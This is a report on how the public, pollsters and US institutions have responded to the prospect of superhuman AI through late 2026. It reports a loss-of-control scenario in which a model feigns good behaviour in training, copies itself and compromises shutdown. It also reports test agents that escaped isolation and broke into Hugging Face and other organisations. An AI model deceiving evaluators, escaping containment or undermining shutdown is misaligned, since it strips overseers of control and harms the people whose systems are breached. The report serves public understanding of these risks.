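# How Society and Its Institutions Have Responded to the Prospect of AI That Surpasses Human Abilities

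## What experts have warned of, and what would count as a response

Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have warned that machines may surpass human abilities in nearly every field, and that people might then be unable to control them. For most of that time the warning had little practical importance, because no machine came close to such abilities. By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were giving the same warning about systems they expected to build within a few years.

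Whether the warning is right is a separate question from how the public, governments, religious bodies, schools and economic planners have responded to it. An institution can take the prospect seriously and still do nothing useful about it. Because institutions can also do a great deal about AI without considering that prospect, the number of AI laws or policies is by itself a poor measure of their response to it.

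### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Definitions vary enough that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told reporters around the start of September 2026 that its latest model already represented AGI, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report drawing on The Wall Street Journal. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Researchers have not agreed on a technical threshold for its arrival either, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*.

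In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one, with little human involvement. The pace of progress would then depend much more on available computing power than on the number of researchers a company could hire.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, describe one route to it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Developers now rely on human evaluators to penalise a model's bad behaviour, which works as long as the evaluators can recognise it. A system more capable than its evaluators might behave well throughout training in order to be released. By the time anyone discovered its real aims, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the means of shutting it down.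 Researchers try to prevent this through alignment, which means making a system's goals match the ones people intend.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review backed by many governments, lists loss of control as a possible risk from future systems. It judged that existing systems could not yet evade monitoring, plan over long periods and resist shutdown well enough to cause it. The report came out in February, before the events of the summer.

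### Warnings from 1951 to 2025

The mathematician Alan Turing discussed this prospect in a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing did not call for any measures against this, though he expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

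Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in the journal *Science* in 1960 that a machine may act so fast that its operators cannot step in before the damage is done. He therefore asked the people who build such machines to be sure in advance that the purpose they put in is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual tasks could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wanted such a machine built soon and thought human survival depended on it, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

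Almost fifty years later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these remarks into a book-length argument. *Superintelligence* (2014) called for research on the control problem before anyone built a superintelligent machine, and for the builders to cooperate instead of racing. These requests were aimed mainly at researchers and their funders, and governments had little reason to think they were being addressed.

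In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, who launched an AI company the same year. No leading laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no specific measure, which probably helped it attract such a range of signatories.

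In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand than before, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but not the heads of the leading AI companies.

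### The events of 2026

In 2026, AI companies themselves supplied much of the evidence. At the start of the year, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that it was "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power AI would give them.

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which gives figures on how much of its own work it had handed to those models. According to these figures, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. On a standard exercise, making a small AI training program run faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from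 about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Anthropic's models were worse at judging what to do next than at carrying out the work. The company asked Claude to propose the next step at 129 points where one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Its best model proposed a better step than the human's 64% of the time. At points where the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

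The company therefore wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and it expected to use that option if its rivals verifiably did the same. Scientific American reported this as a call for the frontier companies to be ready to slow down. The condition is hard to meet because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever cheats may take the lead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

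Five weeks later, people had an actual incident to point to. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards when the models escaped the environment meant to isolate them. Working as agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves), they coordinated without human direction and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI software. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI noticed something suspicious on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

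Days later Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Because these were test conditions and OpenAI reported no harm to its customers, the breach is weak evidence about how AI products behave in ordinary use. It is better evidence about oversight, since one of the best-equipped companies in the field took six days to notice what its systems had done.

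In late July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO on slowing* (2026).

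On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts sincere. But he argued that no company could build such systems responsibly while racing others, and that the decision should not belong to private companies alone. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he wanted coordination between the laboratories and, if necessary, "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

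Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The percentage is a personal judgement, and other experts would give very different figures. The remark about the missing plan deserves more weight, because Hubinger leads that work and had no obvious reason to understate its progress.

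Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, might within six to twelve months take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. The essay sets out three steps:

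1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

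Amodei also said he had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* listed reasons the results might fall short of the headlines, including competition law and investors' reactions. Amodei had himself said that pacing did not mean halting model training.

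In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general pacing of the frontier. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps to the industry. Leaders who call for slowing down may mean quite different things by it. The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the June post's support for having an option to pause.

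The year's last prominent warning came from Meta. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could hardly keep control of fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his appeal for the whole industry to leave its "default path". In a separate post, Wang cited Meta's own record, including delaying the launch of its Muse agent by some months. Common Dreams collected reactions, including one from Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who agreed with the thrust of the message but noted that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down or asked the government to make it do so.

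### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, and they finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November the independent evaluator METR estimated that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take people up to 27 hours. That month, Common Dreams reported, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, found with Claude's help. Another Claude model, in its first weeks of use on important software, found more than ten thousand serious security flaws, faster than people could repair them. These systems can still make elementary mistakes in long projects, and people still do much of the work of deciding which research problems are worth pursuing. No AI system has yet designed and trained its own successor without people.

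### From noticing to capacity

Responses to a prospect like this differ in depth, and four steps mark the difference. Suppose a finance ministry draws most of its revenue from taxes on wages:

1. It notices the prospect when the minister tells parliament that AI may take over most paid work and that the ministry's revenue would fall with it.
2. It deliberates when officials estimate the loss under several scenarios, take evidence from people who disagree, and publish the options.
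3. It commits itself when parliament passes a law that, say, brings in a new tax on capital once wages fall below a stated share of national income.
4. It builds the capacity to act when the tax authority has the staff, data and software to collect that tax and has tried them out.

An institution's response can progress from noticing to deliberation, commitment and capacity, and it can stop after any of these. Most of the burden comes with the last two. Wang's post is a clear case of noticing. Anthropic offered deliberation in June when it promised to bring policymakers, researchers and rival companies together to discuss a pause. Its September promise to admit evaluators was a commitment, and their arrival was the beginning of capacity, though evaluators can only report what they find unless somebody also has the power to stop a training run.

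Much of what institutions do about AI falls outside this scale. Two questions help to sort it: would the institution have done the same if it expected AI to stay at its present level, and would the measure still matter if superhuman AI arrived? A law against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) addresses a harm that existing products cause. Legislators have good reason to pass it even if AI never improves again, and it would not help anyone restrain a system more capable than its makers. A school that bans chatbots in class may help pupils keep practising essay writing, but the ban does not show that the school has considered what they should learn if machines come to do most graduate work better than graduates.

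Such measures can count indirectly, through the agencies they create. If a deepfake law creates an agency with a legal right to inspect models and engineers who know how to do it, that agency may be useful for much larger purposes. A ban that the police enforce with their existing staff doesn't count in this way, because it creates no such agency.

### What preparation might include

MacAskill and Moorhouse have made the fullest attempt to list what institutions would have to prepare for. They start from the growth of research effort. When they wrote, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running them about tenfold, so the number of AI "workers" at a given level of ability could grow some 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once the AI share of research rivals the human share, total effort would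 grow at closer to the AI rate, and they think a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. Physical experiments would hold some fields back, and the trends might not last. But even if progress were considerably slower than they project, institutions would have far less time than they are used to.

People would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to living through the last hundred years of invention while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Loss of control is only the first of the "grand challenges" they expect in those conditions. The rest of their list runs as follows:

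- highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals
- concentration of power, since a ruler with an automated army and civil service no longer needs soldiers and officials to cooperate
- the locking-in of one regime's values, perhaps for a very long time
- AI agents and digital minds: who is liable when an agent does harm, and whether some AI systems deserve protection or rights
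- the ownership of resources in space
- competition that rewards the companies and countries most willing to cut corners
- damage to public reasoning from machine persuasion, along with the chance to improve it through better fact-checking and forecasting
- sharing the new wealth
- whatever nobody has thought of yet

Some of these dangers would arrive before any AI able to help with them, so preparing for them can't be left to a later system. For example, a group that used mid-level AI to seize control of a state would be unlikely to ask a more advanced system to restore the constitution. The argument for putting off most of the list is that if superintelligence is misaligned, nothing else will matter, and if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in part. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, for instance, because it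 would probably come late.

Other opportunities close early. The United States and China might each accept a guaranteed share of the gains from AI while neither knows which will be ahead, but once one has won, it would have no reason to accept. Treaties, elections and training take years, however capable AI becomes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

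Governments could prepare by raising salaries for technical experts and dropping hiring rules that exclude skilled people who lack the required certificates. They could also remove the procurement and secrecy rules that, in early 2025, made it hard for British and American officials in sensitive posts to use the best models. Companies and the public could decide in advance what an AI system should do if a president ordered it to act against the constitution. Countries could spread data centres and chip production among several democracies. They could also begin drafting laws on digital minds and property in space.

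MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose agreeing beforehand on a trigger that marks the start of the explosion, since a series of modest advances may never produce a moment when everyone accepts that something has changed. Their example is the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's figures from June show how hard this would be to measure. Claude was writing four-fifths of the code, but people were still choosing most of the problems, and the company distrusted its own measure of output. A government that meant to act on the trigger would need access to records like these, and staff able to interpret them, well before the trigger was reached.

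## What the public believes, and how much it matters to them

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans had heard that AI companies were asking for a slowdown in their own industry. In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed that news, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share of Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity, or worry that it might, is harder to establish, and ranges from a sixth to nearly three-quarters depending on the poll.

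### How many people fear the worst

The most quoted figure is that 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. It comes from an online poll of 2,064 people that the London firm Public First ran for Politico between 13 and 15 September, just after Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A month later, Ipsos asked about extinction for ABC News and The Washington Post, and 33% saw a "high risk", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

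Most of the gap comes from people who see a moderate risk. Politico's 63% includes them, but they would have had no reason to tell ABC's pollsters that the risk was high. Without them, Politico's figure falls to 37%.

Two other polls fit the same pattern. Quinnipiac University asked only whether people were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 73% were, according to *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June whether extinction was likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought so, though the poll was taken before the Hugging Face breach.

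| What respondents had to say | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University, September |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Politico and Public First, September |
| There is at least a significant risk | 37% | Politico and Public First, September |
| There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, October |
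| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, May–June |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico and Public First, September |

About a third of Americans seem to think the danger is serious, and roughly another third seem uneasy about it. Many probably don't hold these views firmly. YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). But 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both statements. They may have meant that AI would equal people without overtaking them, but I suspect few had compared the two answers.

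Loss of control is also seldom the main worry. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same ordering. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or falling out of human control, they leaned towards the economy.

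### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS between 16 and 18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to combine with a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Public First asked about a pause. It found that 48% wanted one to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know.

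Support was highest for a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI until a federal regulator existed and permanently ban superintelligence. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, polled more than 1,300 likely voters and found 68% in favour and 25% against, Common Dreams reported. Among Republicans, 63% were in favour. The firm published the result the day after Coxon's resignation, so most of the interviews probably took place before that news.

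This contradicts the CBS result less than it might seem to. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's AI products in use, so a person could support the bill without wanting to stop AI. But respondents had to give one answer covering both the temporary pause and the permanent ban, so we can't tell how many wanted only one of them. Mentioning a new regulator and clear rules also makes a pause sound more orderly than it might turn out to be.

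Answers about competition with China also depend on how the question is asked. Most people wanted to stay ahead when CBS's pollsters asked about it separately, but when an Ipsos poll for Reuters made people choose, 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put staying ahead of the rest of the world first. In a poll for the Associated Press by NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important goal for the government, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

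News organisations commissioned most of these polls and had no obvious interest in a particular answer, but others come from groups that want regulation. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 and 2025 open letters, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults in which just under two-thirds backed a pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports 86% support for a guaranteed off switch. Such groups choose which questions to ask, and few people would object to an off switch in the abstract. But Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found 86% support for independent safety standards, so the sponsors alone can't explain the high numbers.

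### What has changed since 2023

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. The best early comparison for the Sanders-Casar result is a YouGov poll of 1,118 people, conducted for the AI Policy Institute in early September 2023. Vox reported that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. When the question included the possibility that American companies might fall behind China, 67% still wanted limits on how powerful models could become, and 14% disagreed.

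The questions were worded too differently for 63% and 68% to show a trend. But a majority already supported preventing superintelligence in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The breach and the resignations of 2026 may have made people more aware of the subject, but they did not create that majority.

YouGov has repeatedly asked adults how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. By November the total was 43% of 1,989 adults, with 18% very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). It then fell to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, before rising from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

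The latest results divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about this outcome rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and slipped from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The word "concerned" is ambiguous, because a person may be concerned about something very unlikely if it would be terrible enough. That ambiguity was present in every poll, so it doesn't explain why the two groups moved apart.

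Other autumn polls confirm the split on risk. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. Politico's poll was a partial exception, with 17% of people on each side saying AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. If the trend continues, politicians may find it harder to treat loss of control as a shared problem, even though majorities in both parties told Data for Progress they would support a ban.

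Hostility to AI in general has grown more steadily than fear of extinction. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expect AI to negatively affect society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

### How much it weighs in a vote

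In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought human extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, while only about 2% thought extinction likely and included AI. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people who see no effect on their own lives, and that a crisis could change this quickly.

By the autumn, AI ranked higher on long lists of issues, but still in the lower half. In the spring it had ranked 29th of 39, though no issue had gained more importance, according to Gizmodo. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that in October 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote. That placed it eleventh of sixteen issues, just behind abortion and gun policy, while the economy came first with 84%. In an AP-NORC poll the same month,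 about four in ten voters wanted AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, and eight in ten wanted the same for lowering living costs, as Boston 25 News reported in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

Pew's and The Argument's figures are compatible, because a person can call ten issues very important but name only two as their top issues. Politicians deciding where to spend their effort have to care about those two. Pew's question also covers AI as a whole, including job losses and schoolwork.

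Voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to vote for. AP-NORC found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79% worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of whole industries. CBS News had found in the spring that most people doubted government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately. People who doubt that the government can act on an issue may reasonably vote on other issues.

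### What the exit poll can show

AI appeared to matter much more to voters after the midterm elections on 3 November. NBC reported that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* (2026) and many others repeated the figure. A data centre is a warehouse of computers, and the ones that train and run AI models can use as much electricity as a city.

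The question joins two subjects that people may dislike for different reasons. A pensioner with a rising electricity bill, a programmer afraid of losing work and someone who fears extinction could all say yes to it, and so could a builder who wanted more data centres. The 56% is therefore at best an upper limit on the share of voters for whom superhuman AI was a major factor, and the question gives no lower limit. It may also be common for voters to call an issue a "major factor". In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 100,000 voters, nine in ten put the cost of living in the top two categories, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026).

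News outlets then shortened the subject in different ways. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. The AP story says about a quarter of voters called "AI" crucial. These accounts may not be independent evidence because, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026), the firm SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for several outlets at once.

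Before the election, Pew asked about the two subjects separately. On data centres, 61% of voters said they disliked politicians who supported building them nearby, and only 8% said they liked such politicians. Even among Republicans, about three times as many disliked these politicians as liked them.

Most of the evidence on why people oppose data centres points to local problems. In a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 American adults, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity prices, water use and noise, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026). In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, who directs a civics institute at Ohio Northern University, cited electricity bills and strain on the grid. An organiser for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida told Mother Jones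 that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door he knocked on (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026).

The timing also suggests that warnings about superhuman AI played a small part in opposition to data centres. The public was evenly split on data centres in September 2025, according to Brookings (2026), and by the following March two-thirds opposed having one nearby. That was before the Hugging Face breach, Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown. In October, after all three, the ABC poll found that about two-thirds still opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and somewhat more opposed them in their own communities. The poll questions are not identical, but the similar results make a large effect from the summer's events unlikely.

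Some evidence, however, suggests that fear of AI may feed opposition to data centres. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose a local data centre, while those who expect it to help society are more open to one. The link could equally come from distrust of technology companies, or from people who first resented a building site and then came to dislike AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* calls fear of extinction and opposition to data centres "two distinct channels" of hostility to the same thing, which fits the polls better than treating them as one movement.

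### What people were willing to work for

Answering a survey takes almost no effort, so it helps to look at how people voted. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Totals vary with the definition and the period. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites the election reference site Ballotpedia, which counted 47 measures over the whole year, 46 of them decided in favour of greater limits. The exception in both counts was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review requirements for large industrial projects.

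Mother Jones reported that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and that 77% of voters across all the measures chose restrictions. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres and recalled three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

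This is much deeper engagement than any poll can record, but the measures are about data centres. Many of them cap electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts, or last for a fixed period such as 180 days. Towns would have had the same reasons to pass them even if they had expected AI to advance no further. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she did not oppose AI in general. Such limits might slow the growth of computing power if enough places passed them, but companies could also build elsewhere.

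Campaigners against superintelligence have achieved nothing comparable. The Future of Life Institute has collected prominent signatures, and PauseAI, a group founded in 2023, has organised protests outside AI companies' offices, most of them small. But their campaign has begun to overlap with the one over data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after a campaign that centred on data centres. In a September video, Lawrence also called for a pause on the development of AI models, citing the danger of a rogue AI hacker or an engineered bioweapon. Voters may not have chosen him for that reason, but people who fear losing control of AI now have an ally whom the data-centre campaign helped to elect.

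### What an hour of argument did at Harvard

Most people who answer polls about AI that surpasses human abilities have thought little about it. An event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 offered a small test of what happens when people hear the argument at length. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, presented the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

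In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 people present, 129 answered before the event and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match 89 who had done both.

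The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer: 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. The movement depended heavily on how much they had already read or heard about the subject:

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
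|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. Newcomers and experts had started from similar estimates, so the gap between them came from the event. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers. Either the argument persuades people who haven't heard it before, or newcomers are easier to sway because they don't yet know the counterarguments. The data can't show which explanation is right, and the fall in the experts' estimates comes from just two people.

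The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% agreed beforehand with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, rising to 96% afterward. Agreement was 70% in a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters and about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question about the probability of disaster in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

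The study also had no comparison group, and it didn't follow up with participants, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Some people may have given higher answers out of politeness to the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. A larger study by AI Impacts, a research group, suggests that arguments usually have a smaller effect. About 570 people read arguments about AI risk, and those who saw no counterarguments raised their estimates by an average of 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary. Among those who also read counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them.

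### Other countries and organised deliberation

Much less is known about what people outside the United States think of superhuman AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes from 2011 to 2025. The United States accounted for 28% of them, Germany for about 10%, Britain for 9% and China for 8%. Many covered trust in AI for healthcare, policing or driving, but the researchers were surprised to find AGI "almost absent" from the empirical work. Academics, like most pollsters before 2026, had mainly asked about products people could already imagine using.

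In one British survey, researchers asked people to name, without suggestions, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. Surveys that name AI in the question get much larger numbers because they suggest it to people who would not have raised it themselves. The 9% is probably closer to the share who already had the danger in mind, at least before the news of 2026.

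A citizens' assembly requires more of people than a poll does. Organisers choose members by lot, give them days or weeks to question witnesses with opposing views, and ask them for joint recommendations. Governments have used assemblies for abortion and climate policy, and a few exercises have dealt with AI. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI in the European Union. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. Neither exercise was about superintelligence. An assembly on that subject could make its members choose between slowing AI down and developing it faster than China, a choice that CBS's respondents were able to avoid.

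## The United States government

Since 2023 the federal government has moved towards oversight of frontier AI, then away from it, and then part of the way back. By early December 2026 it had a voluntary accord with six companies and a testing scheme whose rules it had not published. Neither chamber of Congress had voted on any of the several strong bills before it.

### From the Senate forums to the defence act

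Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums in the autumn of 2023. Altman, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended the first, and a later one dealt with "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research. They left the drafting of safety laws to Senate committees, and Congress passed none.

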